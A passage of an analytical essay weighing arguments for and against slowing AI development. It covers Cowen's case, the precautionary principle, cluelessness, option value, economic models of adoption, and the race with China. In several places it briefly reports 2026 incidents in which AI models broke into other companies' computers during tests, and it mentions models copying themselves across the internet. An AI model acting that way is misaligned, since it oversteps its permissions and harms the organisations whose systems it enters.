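Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, against −17 for the treatment. Minimax regret favours the treatment, because its largest regret is 5, against 7 for doing nothing. Slowing AI could likewise work, prove unnecessary, or cause large losses and still fail. Anyone who fears that last outcome most can regard going ahead with AI development as the cautious choice.

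### Risks on both sides

Sunstein's main objection to a strong precautionary principle is that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk to health or the environment. The principle therefore "leads in no direction at all". People think it gives guidance only because they ignore some of the risks. They may notice the hazards of a new technology, for instance, while assuming that nature is benign.

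The objection supports Cowen's position on AI. He wrote on Marginal Revolution that AI can help with other existential risks, so blocking it as a precaution may leave humanity exposed to an engineered pandemic that AI could have stopped. The precautionary principle would therefore forbid both building AI and refusing to build it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, that Sunstein attacks a version of the precautionary principle that hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. For AI, one could compare only the extinction risks. The superforecasters' median estimates were 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 1% for extinction from any cause, which leaves roughly 0.6% for all other causes, though medians do not add up exactly. AI would have to remove about three-fifths of that other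 risk this century to offset its own. It might still be worth having for the risks it removed after 2100, or for its ordinary benefits. But the comparison depends on probability estimates, so someone who thinks the probabilities are unknown cannot use it to support either side.

Sunstein has since moved towards precaution in extreme cases. According to the publisher, his later book *Averting Catastrophe* argues that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. The abstract of his *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* names artificial intelligence as a possible example of such uncertainty. His objection is therefore a good reason to consider the risks of slowing down as well, but he would not accept it as a general justification for going ahead.

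The principle also faces a logical objection. One formal version rules out whichever of two acts is more likely to end in catastrophe, and treats the acts as equally acceptable if the chances are the same. Suppose two AI policies each carry a 1% chance of extinction, but one is more likely to produce a malaria vaccine. That version treats them as equally acceptable, although any sensible person would choose the one more likely to produce the vaccine. The philosopher Martin Peterson had used conflicts of this kind against the principle, and his critics replied that he assumed people could compare all the relevant probabilities and values. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) drops most of those assumptions and shows that the conflict remains. One of Stewart's examples of deep uncertainty is whether slowing AI research would help prevent extinction or delay large improvements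 in millions of lives.

The vaccine example is easy to repair by letting other considerations break ties, so Stewart proves a separate result for versions of the principle that do this. These results rule out a principle that responds to catastrophe in a fixed way whatever else is at stake. They do not show that people should ignore catastrophes, and they do not support proceeding.

### Cluelessness

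The problem of ignorance on both sides is much older than AI, and in its general form it threatens every attempt to judge acts by their results. Philosophers call it cluelessness: people have no idea whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. A driver who stops at a traffic light slightly delays other drivers, which changes when some of them conceive children and therefore which children are born. One of those children may become a dictator, or stop someone else from becoming one. After a few generations, the unforeseen effects of stopping are far larger than the intended ones.

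The philosopher James Lenman made the argument well known in 2000 with a story about D-Day. The commanders must choose between two beaches and have no military reason to prefer either. One will probably turn out much better for the future of civilisation, but nobody knows which. They do know that landing on one of the beaches will break a dog's leg. Lenman thought the dog gave them at best an extremely weak reason to choose the other beach, because its injury is tiny compared with the unknown consequences. He doubted whether people who know so little about the consequences of their acts can judge those acts by them at all.

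Hilary Greaves's article *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguished two kinds of case, which a forum post, *Summary of Cluelessness by Hilary Greaves*, calls simple and complex. Helping an old woman across the road is a simple case. It might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might leaving her on the kerb, and every such possibility is exactly as plausible for one choice as for the other. These possibilities cancel out, so the choice can be based on the benefit to her.

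In complex cases, the reasons to expect good and bad effects do not cancel out. Giving away mosquito nets, for example, saves children from malaria, but it may also change a country's population growth and politics. There are specific reasons to think some of these effects are good and others bad, and nobody knows how to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believed.

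Whether or not the distinction holds up, AI is plainly like the mosquito net case. The case for speed rests on particular mechanisms, such as competition with China, and the case for delay rests on different ones, such as the time researchers need for alignment. Because the mechanisms differ, we can't assume that they cancel out and decide by the near-term benefits.

The forum post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, which shares its title with Lenman's article, replies that high stakes nobody can see do not undermine ordinary judgments of expected value. It adds that the question of what matters comes before whether people can track it. This is a good reason to keep caring about results, but it does not help anyone weigh the mechanisms they can see.

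Extinction is also unusual because its long-run effects are fairly easy to foresee. If everyone dies, there will be no later dictators or cures. The uncertainty is about what humanity would do if it survived. Someone completely clueless about that cannot be sure that survival is good on balance, but few people on either side of the AI debate, and certainly not Cowen, are that clueless.

### Cowen's answer in 2006

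Long before the AI debate, Cowen argued in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006) that radical uncertainty about the distant future should not stop people from judging acts by their consequences.

Cowen's main example is a suicide bomber with a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan. Stopping the bomber will change who is born afterwards, and might lead to the birth of another Hitler. Letting the bomb go off might lead to disarmament. But nobody would be relieved to hear that it had exploded. Stopping it saves millions of lives now, and the distant future is unpredictable either way. Cowen added that there is always some chance that the future is short, perhaps because of an asteroid strike. If the effects beyond that point truly can't be calculated, the decision should rest on the case in which only the near effects matter.

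Cowen used a comparison of composers to explain why the dog on the beach seems to count for so little. Someone who thinks Mozart and Beethoven are roughly equal would not change their mind over one newly discovered two-minute piece by Beethoven, but fifty new symphonies as good as his best would persuade them that Beethoven was greater. Because only large effects can change the result of such a rough comparison, Cowen concluded that uncertainty is a reason to pay less attention to small consequences and more to very large ones. He called this view "big event consequentialism".

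He also argued that people seldom know nothing, and that even a slight idea about something important is enough to guide a choice. Suppose the commanders on D-Day learn that one of two beaches would be better in a windstorm, though storms are very rare at that time of year. If they have no other reason to prefer either beach, they should choose that one.

Cowen's examples of big events support both sides of the argument about AI. They include saving children from smallpox, reducing world poverty and spreading liberal democracy. An AI system that cured diseases would belong on this list, and so might a longer American lead in AI, if it protects democracy. But the list also includes preventing the use of nuclear weapons, and Cowen wrote that the bomber could stand for any decision affecting "the long-term prospects of our civilization". He also imagined attacks that would devastate the whole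 world, which he thought made the case for acting even clearer.

Extinction is the largest event of this kind, so by size alone the article's reasoning supports preventing it. But everybody in the Manhattan example knows there is a bomb, whereas people in the AI debate disagree about whether the danger exists. The windstorm example is closer to the AI case. Even a slight reason to think that fast development raises the chance of extinction should count for something, however uncertain everything else is. But the commanders gave up nothing by choosing the better beach in a storm, while people who slow AI may give up large benefits. Anyone deciding whether to slow AI has to compare a small or unknown chance of an immense loss with a better chance of a large gain, and the article offers no way to do that without probabilities.

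Cowen's later remarks lean towards preventing extinction. In *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility*, a contribution to a 2019 online debate, he said he would put special weight on the harm of extinction. He would refuse to play double or nothing with the galaxy at odds of 51 to 49, although that bet gains 2% on average. In the two-state table, doubling the weight on the disaster to −2,000 lowers the probability of disaster at which slowing becomes better from 1.9% to about 1%. However, he said his arguments apply best to outcomes within current growth trajectories, which AI may depart from.

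On the other hand, Cowen expects fewer future lives than many people who worry about extinction do. In the 2018 interview, he guessed that humanity would last for centuries with about ten billion people at a time, but not for 50,000 years. If that population lasted 500 years and each person lived for 80, there would be about 60 billion future lives. Some writers estimate trillions, so extinction would prevent far fewer lives on Cowen's view than on theirs, but still more than seven times the present population.

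In the article, Cowen also warns anyone who favors a definite policy against overconfidence. He compares political opinions to bets on a slightly crooked roulette wheel, where the best available number still loses nearly every time. He asks how arrogant a person should be if their view has a 2% chance of being right and each rival view has a 1.5% chance. This warning applies to people who call for a worldwide moratorium. It also applies to the claim in the March post that the longer a historical perspective one takes, "the more obvious" it becomes that society should take the plunge.

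### Selective agnosticism

Someone fully agnostic about AI could not fill in most of the table. The 100 for proceeding safely and the −1,000 for being overtaken depend on forecasts about AI's benefits and about China, which a consistent agnostic cannot make.

Cowen is most clearly inconsistent when he claims that AI can help with other existential risks, because this is a forecast of how AI will change the chance of extinction. Someone who cannot tell whether AI will raise that chance by escaping human control cannot say that AI will lower it by preventing pandemics. Both claims are based on a mechanism and concern the same technology over much the same period. One can believe either or both, but "nobody can foresee those futures" is not a reason to accept one and dismiss the other.

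The same test applies to people who want to slow AI down. If they argue from ignorance, they have to admit that they do not know what a slowdown would do either. It might give researchers time to solve alignment, or it might instead concentrate power in the governments that enforce it, or let computing power build up so that progress is more sudden when the restrictions end. Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner largely avoid this problem because they think they know something about where AI is heading, and critics can dispute those views.

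Cowen's best answer is that ignorance comes in degrees, a point his 2006 article made about Knightian uncertainty. He might have "no idea" what his birthday surprise will be and "no idea" about intelligent life on other planets, but he knows much more about birthdays. Similarly, someone can be fairly confident about AI's effects over the next few years, because people already use the products and pay for them. They can also be fairly confident that earlier technologies did more good than harm, because that has already happened. A long chain of reasoning about superhuman machines has neither kind of support. This position is coherent and needs no general rule for choosing in ignorance, but it requires giving up the claim that all the possibilities are equally distant.

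The answer is strongest for the AI that people have now. The benefits with the best evidence come from existing systems and modest improvements on them, and society could keep those while holding off on building machines far more capable than people. Mowshowitz took roughly this position when he welcomed GPT-4 but feared its successors. People have as little experience of the benefits of superhuman systems as of their dangers, and these systems may not turn out as well as past inventions did.

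Extinction is also not necessarily a long-term question. Cowen has since joined the statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. He could still reply that we can foresee AI's capabilities but not their consequences, but then we can't foresee their great benefits either.

When Wiblin asked Cowen in 2018 about redesigning human personalities through genetic engineering, Cowen said that most people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried". He reasoned that if civilisation was on an acceptable path and something possibly more important than nuclear weapons was coming, people should probably worry more than cheer, though it might all work out wonderfully. In 2023 he professed much the same ignorance about AI but recommended going ahead. The main difference in his reasoning is the no-stasis premise. In 2018 he thought people had an acceptable path to lose,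 but by 2023 he thought that path was ending whatever they did.

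## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The rules for choosing without probabilities treat the decision about AI as one that people make once. In practice, people can often delay a decision to learn more, and doing so is most valuable when one of the options is permanent. If a company builds a system that kills everyone, nobody can undo the decision. If society waits five years to build a system that turns out to be safe, it loses five years of benefits but can usually still have the rest. Uncertainty can therefore be a reason to wait, as long as waiting helps reduce it.

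### Option value

Option value is what people gain by delaying an irreversible choice until they know more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of wild land that somebody wants to develop. People can build on the land later if they wait, but they cannot turn it back into wilderness once they have built. Arrow and Fisher showed that if people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, the expected benefits of developing it now must be higher than a simple comparison of averages suggests, because building removes the chance to use what they learn. This is true even for someone who does not mind risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in the same year, showing that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices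 too often.

Suppose, for illustration, that going ahead with AI is worth 100 if AI is safe and −1,000 if it is not, and that there is a 5% chance it is not. Going ahead is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45 on average. Waiting a few years lowers the value of safe AI to 90, but if people discover a danger in that time, they drop the project and the outcome is worth 0.

| Choice | Average value |
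|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 45 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 35.5 |
| Wait, with a 19% chance of exposing a real danger | 45 |
| Wait, and be certain to expose any real danger | 85.5 |

Waiting is better than going ahead if it has more than a 19% chance of revealing a real danger. This threshold is low because the possible loss is both large and permanent. If people could switch off a dangerous system after losing only 10, going ahead would be worth 94.5, and even perfect information would not make waiting worthwhile.

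The 19% figure applies if people act on every warning and there are no false alarms. If they ignore half of the warnings, the investigation has to expose a danger 38% of the time. If they always act, but one safe system in ten fails the test and is lost for good, the figure is 36%.

The result also depends on how likely the danger is. At Alexander's 33%, waiting is worthwhile even if it has only a 2% chance of exposing the danger. At 1%, that chance must be 99%, and at the superforecasters' 0.38%, waiting is never worthwhile on these values. Someone wholly agnostic about the likelihood of danger therefore cannot use option value to argue for delay, just as Cowen cannot use ignorance to argue for speed. Uncertainty also gives people no reason to wait if they will know no more in five years than they do today.

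### Learning by building

Cowen's strongest reply starts from that last point. In his answer to Alexander on Marginal Revolution, he suggested that nobody can do much more for safety until they have seen more AI progress. If he is right, people learn nothing from a pause, and in the example they are choosing between 35.5 and 45. They would bear the losses from the delay and then face the same danger as before.

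There is a good case for waiting. The break-ins of 2026 showed researchers how large groups of AI agents can behave, which they could hardly have learned from GPT-4. The mathematician John von Neumann took a similar view of technology in general in a 1955 essay, which *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes at length. He thought that most first guesses about technological changes were wrong and that it would be unreasonable to ask in advance for "a complete recipe". He expected safety to come from a long series of small, correct decisions. But he also blamed the danger on the speed of progress, and people need time to make such decisions.

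People can learn about AI's dangers by building it only if they see a warning before the disaster. Cowen's reply therefore needs intermediate systems that are capable enough to reveal the danger but not capable enough to kill everyone. Suppose developers first build such a system, and the delay to the final one lowers the value of safe AI from 100 to 97. If AI is dangerous, there is a 10% chance that the intermediate system causes the catastrophe. If it doesn't, there is a 50% chance that it exposes the danger in time. This plan is worth about 65, which is more than either building the final system immediately or waiting idly.

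If people learn mainly by building, they should build in steps and be ready to stop between them. Cowen says AI is happening anyway, which makes stopping sound impossible. He may have meant that seeing more of the progress could still help people repair a dangerous system they cannot abandon. But they would then have to learn from that progress how to fix the system as well as what is wrong with it, and developers would have to find the fix while still building at full speed.

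Developers can also learn without building anything larger. OpenAI spent six months working on GPT-4's behaviour before releasing it. Companies can give a new system to a few testers before releasing it publicly, and researchers can study existing models, which nobody understands well. In the example, these methods together need only a 19% chance of exposing a real danger. But it is unclear how much anyone can learn about superhuman systems from weaker ones.

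Extra time can also be used to make AI safer, not just to learn whether it is safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that has to keep its monthly risk of catastrophe near or below 1% without falling more than a year behind schedule. The main scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including an estimated 75% chance of catastrophe over eighteen months of development at full speed. To meet the limit, safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. This would take about 17 of the 30 months available if the company put all of its computing power into safety research.

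If the research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the company cannot keep both promises. Under one plan, the company does safety research first and development afterwards. At the lowest research productivity for which this plan meets both limits, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. But nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan also points out that slowing down does not make the step to a stronger model less dangerous, and it exposes people to the models already in use for longer. A slowdown without more safety research could therefore increase the risk.

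### How fast to adopt

Economists have modelled the same choice as a question of how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be harmful, and that some sectors cannot stop using once they adopt it. Its numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen and, if one is coming, an average wait of twenty years. When it arrives, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop, and the damage in each of them is between one and five times what the sector would produce.

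Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the 20% falls to about 8% after twenty such years and 3% after forty. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology in a few sectors, starting with those where it could do least harm, and to speed up as confidence grows. Under this policy, adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more powerful technology can do more damage, so it should spread more slowly. Private companies would adopt it too fast, since they bear only part of the damage.

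Acemoglu and Lensman call this a first attempt and warn that the conclusions depend on the assumptions. The disaster in their model reduces output but leaves people alive to decide what to do next, unlike extinction. Most importantly for Cowen's reply, people in the model learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. That assumption may be reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks. But if the danger comes from machines far more capable than people, forty uneventful years without such machines would be very weak evidence that they are safe.

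In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that people discover harm only by using AI, and that more use makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 35% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 per period. Using AI everywhere in the first period loses 0.4 on average. It also reveals whether AI is harmful, so people can stop if it is and continue if it is not, which is worth 0.65 on average in the second period. A regulator should therefore adopt AI at once, despite the expected loss in the first period. If adoption is irreversible, the regulator should not adopt AI at all.

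The table shows Gans's general results relative to a world in which people cannot learn about the harm. Optimists here are regulators who would adopt AI even without learning more, and pessimists are those who would not.

| Where people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

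Gans provides the best formal support for Cowen's reply, but is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses and misinformation, which people can observe and respond to. Extinction is irreversible, and nobody would be left to learn from it.

In the model in Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn both from building the technology and from the passage of time. A regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others. The technology cannot be rolled back once it advances. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the technology may advance in each period and moving the cap as evidence comes in. They assume that the regulator can enforce a cap, and their proof does not establish where it should be.

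In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 pause letter seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by building them. This supports Cowen's view as it applies to the models of the past three years. The break-ins a month later do not clearly refute that judgment, since they were also a case of learning from powerful systems without a catastrophe. It is harder to say whether the next three years will also pass without one, because the systems will be more capable.

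### What a delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI is going to cure most diseases, some people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived, and they can't benefit later. The claim that people can still have a delayed benefit is therefore true of humanity as a whole but not of every person.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses these deaths to argue for speed. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only people alive now and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as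 the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

That figure compares launching now with never launching. If people can wait while safety improves, they should do so for as long as another year lowers the risk from AI by more than the ordinary risk of dying that year. Bostrom puts the ordinary risk at 2.5% a year, based on people having an average of 40 years left to live. If the risk from AI starts at 33% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by about 3.3 percentage points, which is more than the 2.5% risk of dying during that year, so waiting is better. The table applies his formula to other cases.

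| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 33% | Launch now | Wait 5.4 years | Wait 3.3 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Waiting is often pointless if safety improves very slowly, and it doesn't need to last long if safety improves very quickly. But the formula allows a launch at high risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, then under the formula it is best to launch once the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19%.

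Bostrom's simplification also overstates the harm of short delays. Spreading deaths evenly over time gives a 2.5% risk of dying in the first year, but most people's deaths are decades away, and 62 million deaths a year are only about 0.75% of the world's population. With 0.75% in the formula, launching in the next few years makes sense only when the risk from launching is down to about 6%. An 85-year-old still stands to lose a lot from a year's delay, and Bostrom notes that people who are old or ill have more reason than the young to want an early launch.

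In more detailed versions of the model, Bostrom makes Cowen's point about learning more precise. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a complete system to study, so he would move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan is better than either constant speed or an early pause if the finished system is harmless until its developers release it. Developers cannot assume this, because the models that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 did so during tests.

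Critics have objected to the purpose of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as well as to its details. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called the paper's support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, although it disclaims any policy recommendation. Bostrom replied that he sees the interests of existing people as only one part of ethics, but one worth examining separately. In his preface to the online version, he says that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk but left it for later work that might never get done.

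Leaving out future generations greatly raises the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a delay. Suppose AI would stop every death from the day it arrived, so that 62 million people would die during a year's delay. If only people alive today count, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Adding the 60 billion future lives implied by Cowen's guess about how long humanity will last reduces this threshold to 0.09 points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, both thresholds are a tenth as large. These are small changes in risk, but nobody knows whether a year's delay would achieve them.

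Delay also leaves people exposed for longer to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that advanced AI might reduce. McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with the other dangers combined, and to raise it otherwise. The superforecasters' median estimates leave roughly 0.6% for the risk of extinction from other causes by 2100, or about 0.008% a year. Even if AI would immediately remove all of that risk, a year's delay would offset the added exposure by lowering their 0.38% estimate for AI to 0.372%. The added risk from delay therefore looks small, at least for delays of a few years.

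### Growth against extinction

Bostrom measures the benefits of AI mainly in years of life. The economist Charles Jones had earlier asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth alone. In his 2024 model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but may kill everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how much people value becoming richer when they are already rich. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should accept a risk of up to about one in three. If each doubling adds less than the one before, as many economists assume, the limit falls to 2% or less, because the extra income would add little to well-being compared with what people would lose by dying.

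Medical progress can justify more risk than higher consumption can, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. If AI also halved death rates, even the more cautious people in Jones's model would accept an existential risk of about 25%. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on cures than on cheaper goods, and it requires evidence that AI will deliver those cures soon.

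*The AI Dilemma*, a forum post that extends this model to pauses, also shows how fragile such advice can be. In August 2025, the post reported an error in the code behind its results on pausing. With the code corrected, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit COVID, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, though he does not claim this was the right amount.

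Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's entire national output would achieve half of that reduction. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of output each year, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. Spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he tries, even when he gives no weight to future generations, but spending nothing is best when the risk is low and the money does little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much spending would reduce the risk, so Jones has to make an assumption, as Gan does about the effect of time.

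Jones's argument is harder for Cowen to reject than a call for delay, because it assumes AI is coming, doesn't require slowing it down, and is consistent with Cowen's own record of funding alignment work. Cowen could object to the 1% figure, but the view that spending should be near zero also depends on a claim about the size of the risk or about what research can achieve.

### The comparison with climate policy

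In climate policy, people often cited uncertainty as a reason to delay action. In 2001 President George W. Bush cited incomplete scientific knowledge when he declined to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. A year or so later, the political consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the debate. People who worry about AI sometimes see the same reasoning in Cowen's post, since he also concludes from "nobody knows" that we should carry on.

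The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues answered this argument in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (2014). Damage grows faster than temperature, so a wider range of possible warming raises the average damage even if the average warming stays the same. Suppose damage rises with the square of the warming. If warming is certain to be 3 degrees, the damage is 9 units. If it is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5 degrees, the average warming is still 3 degrees, but the damage is either 2.25 or 20.25 units, an average of 11.25.

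The economist Martin Weitzman had gone further in 2009, arguing that scientists cannot confidently rule out extreme warming and that the chance of a catastrophe may shrink more slowly than its size grows. In his model, the average loss then has no limit, and the worst cases dominate any comparison of costs and benefits. Other economists, including William Nordhaus, replied that this happens only under special assumptions about extreme outcomes.

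Both arguments are good replies to the idea that uncertainty is reassuring, but Lewandowsky's does not apply to extinction from AI. Extinction is a single outcome, so the expected loss depends only on its average probability. The expected loss is the same for someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9% as for someone who is sure that it is 5%. Wider uncertainty increases the expected loss only if it raises the average probability, as it does when someone with a very low estimate allows for being wrong.

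Climate scientists also know that more carbon dioxide causes more warming, though they disagree about how much. By contrast, people disagree about whether advanced AI would threaten humanity at all, and evidence about existing systems may not settle the question.

Delay in the climate debate also meant letting companies go on emitting carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the air for centuries, whereas delay in the AI debate means holding off on building systems that might be dangerous. Option value is therefore a more natural argument for caution about AI than it was for climate, where spending on the wrong power plants is hard to reverse too. But nobody has a safer substitute for whatever superhuman AI would provide, while a country that burns less coal can get electricity from the sun and wind.

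## Whether AI development could be slowed at all

Waiting has value only if people can wait. Cowen's no-stasis premise, that the old stability is ending anyway, implies that they cannot.

The premise covers more than AI. Cowen thought that events in Taiwan or advances in biomedicine might also help to end that stability, so Americans could lose it even if no company ever trained another large model. But a war over Taiwan would not expose anyone to machines more capable than people. The danger from such machines is unavoidable only if somebody will build them whatever everyone else decides, so this narrower claim needs evidence.

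### The plane that may not land

Cowen raised the question of boarding a plane that might not land. He answered that the passengers would face the uncertainty even if they stayed at the airport, but he did not claim that the plane was safe.

Mowshowitz partly agreed. He had no hope of preventing GPT-5 and knew nobody who did. But he compared AI to a plane, and said he would refuse to board one with even a 90% chance of landing safely. If he had to fly eventually, he would want to build a different plane first, and if everyone on Earth was going to board one, he would work on airplane safety. This is a good reply to the claim that AI is coming eventually, because its timing and safety are still undecided. It is weaker if someone else is about to force everyone onto a worse plane, as China would in Cowen's argument.

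Mowshowitz also imagines a case in which AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone no matter who builds it, but if China builds it first, any survivors live under a totalitarian government. The race would then give America a reason to build AI first, even though doing so would still carry a 50% chance of killing everyone.

### Popular products and open models

In his reply to Alexander on Marginal Revolution, Cowen cited demand as one reason AI was "all happening anyway", and he was right about that. When The Free Press reprinted his post in May 2023, it reported that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, and use has grown many times over since. No elected government is likely to take these products away.

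However, a limit on training the next generation of models would leave people with the ones they already use. The low marginal cost that Cowen mentioned is for running a finished model, and training a new leading model costs much more. He wrote in 2023 that the costs of scaling up were "not obviously so large any more", but in 2026 he described the major AI companies as spending billions in the hope of future revenue. Only a few companies can spend that much, so a government that wanted to slow the most advanced work would have few to deal with. The number of such companies would grow over time, because better chips and methods make any given level of ability cheaper to reach.

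Governments are reluctant to give up a lead in a technology with military value. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) reports that by March 2026, American intelligence officials were using Anthropic's model Claude to interpret data and plan operations, even as Anthropic and the Defense Department fought over whether to ban it from government work. But governments also tend to restrict technologies they consider militarily important, such as missiles and advanced chips.

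Cowen's remark about open-source models was "Horse, barn door". Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Developers can still decide whether to publish each new model. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that without intervention, today's most advanced dangers will eventually come from open-source models on consumer hardware. If so, slowing the leading laboratories would help only until the followers catch up.

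How long followers take to catch up depends on how much they learn from the leaders. One method is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation in the summer of 2026, while denying that it had ever advocated a ban on open weights. If followers depend heavily on distillation, slowing the leaders slows them too. If they would make the same progress alone, a company with a twelve-month lead that pauses for fifteen months will end up three months behind.

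### The race with China

Cowen doubted that the Chips Act would change what China could do in the medium term, and thought it might even speed China up. The Act, passed in 2022, mainly subsidises chip factories in the United States. Separate Commerce Department rules that October restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Aschenbrenner approved of those restrictions and thought America had a healthy lead. Mowshowitz was not convinced that China could do more than imitate.

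Cowen was closer to the truth about China's ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a reasoning model that nearly matched OpenAI's best released model at the time on tests of mathematics and programming. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, though they were still some months behind the leading American models. It is hard to tell how much of that gap is due to the export controls, because nobody knows what Chinese companies would have built with all the chips they wanted. The controls have also changed over time. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China one of its more powerful chips. A government convinced that it was in a race for survival would be unlikely to allow that.

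Whether a few months' lead matters depends on what the countries are racing towards. An article in Lawfare argues that American superiority in AI brings marginal benefits, which do not justify exempting AI from the cost-benefit analysis applied to every other technology. Mallaby suggests in *The AI Trilemma* that the winner may be the country that puts AI to work across its economy, regardless of who builds the smartest model first. On either view, losing a few months in model development would do little harm.

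The China argument is strongest if AI soon becomes able to improve itself, or gives its first owner an overwhelming military advantage, because a short lead could then be decisive. But people would also have most reason to fear losing control of AI in those conditions, so someone who relies on the argument cannot easily call that danger remote.

### A large alignment programme and independent tests

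Aschenbrenner compared the AI debate to the pandemic, when one loud group wanted "lockdown forever" and another wanted to let the virus spread. He thought both positions were untenable, and that fast work on vaccines, with masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime, had been better than either. He remembered Germany's health minister saying in early March 2020 that there was no need to act because COVID was nothing to worry about, and two days later that there was no need to act because it was inevitable. He saw the same danger in Cowen's fatalism about AI.

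He accepted much of Cowen's practical case. He thought the United States had to beat China, and that the good from AI would probably outweigh the bad. He rejected a six-month pause for several reasons:

- Companies would use the time to prepare a larger training run for the day the pause ended.
- Too few people were working on alignment to make good use of the extra months.
- The models of 2023 posed no imminent catastrophic threat, so stopping then would be crying wolf.
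- America could afford to slow down only once or so before it used up its lead.

He objected that a treaty would be unstable. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if the main AI developers stopped while methods and chips kept improving, a country that broke the agreement could soon overtake them.

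Instead he proposed two things that could begin at once. The first was an "Operation Warp Speed" for alignment, named after the American vaccine programme, with billion-dollar projects and the best machine learning researchers. He thought private money could pay for it. The second was independent testing before release, by groups such as ARC Evals, which later became METR. A company would hold back a model only if the auditors found that it could do catastrophic damage, for example by helping to build a biological weapon or by copying itself across the internet, and only until it passed safety checks. He wanted companies to agree to this voluntarily, and thought the government might later impose the same procedures on any that refused.

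This plan avoids most of Cowen's objections because it requires neither a halt nor a treaty. Its weakness is that it assumes danger begins at release, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. A company would need comparable precautions while training and testing a model. Aschenbrenner also allowed for a later pause if testers found credible evidence of an imminent catastrophe or if AI caused an equivalent of 9/11. The Hugging Face break-in comes closer to that description than anything in 2023, though it did far less damage than he had in mind.

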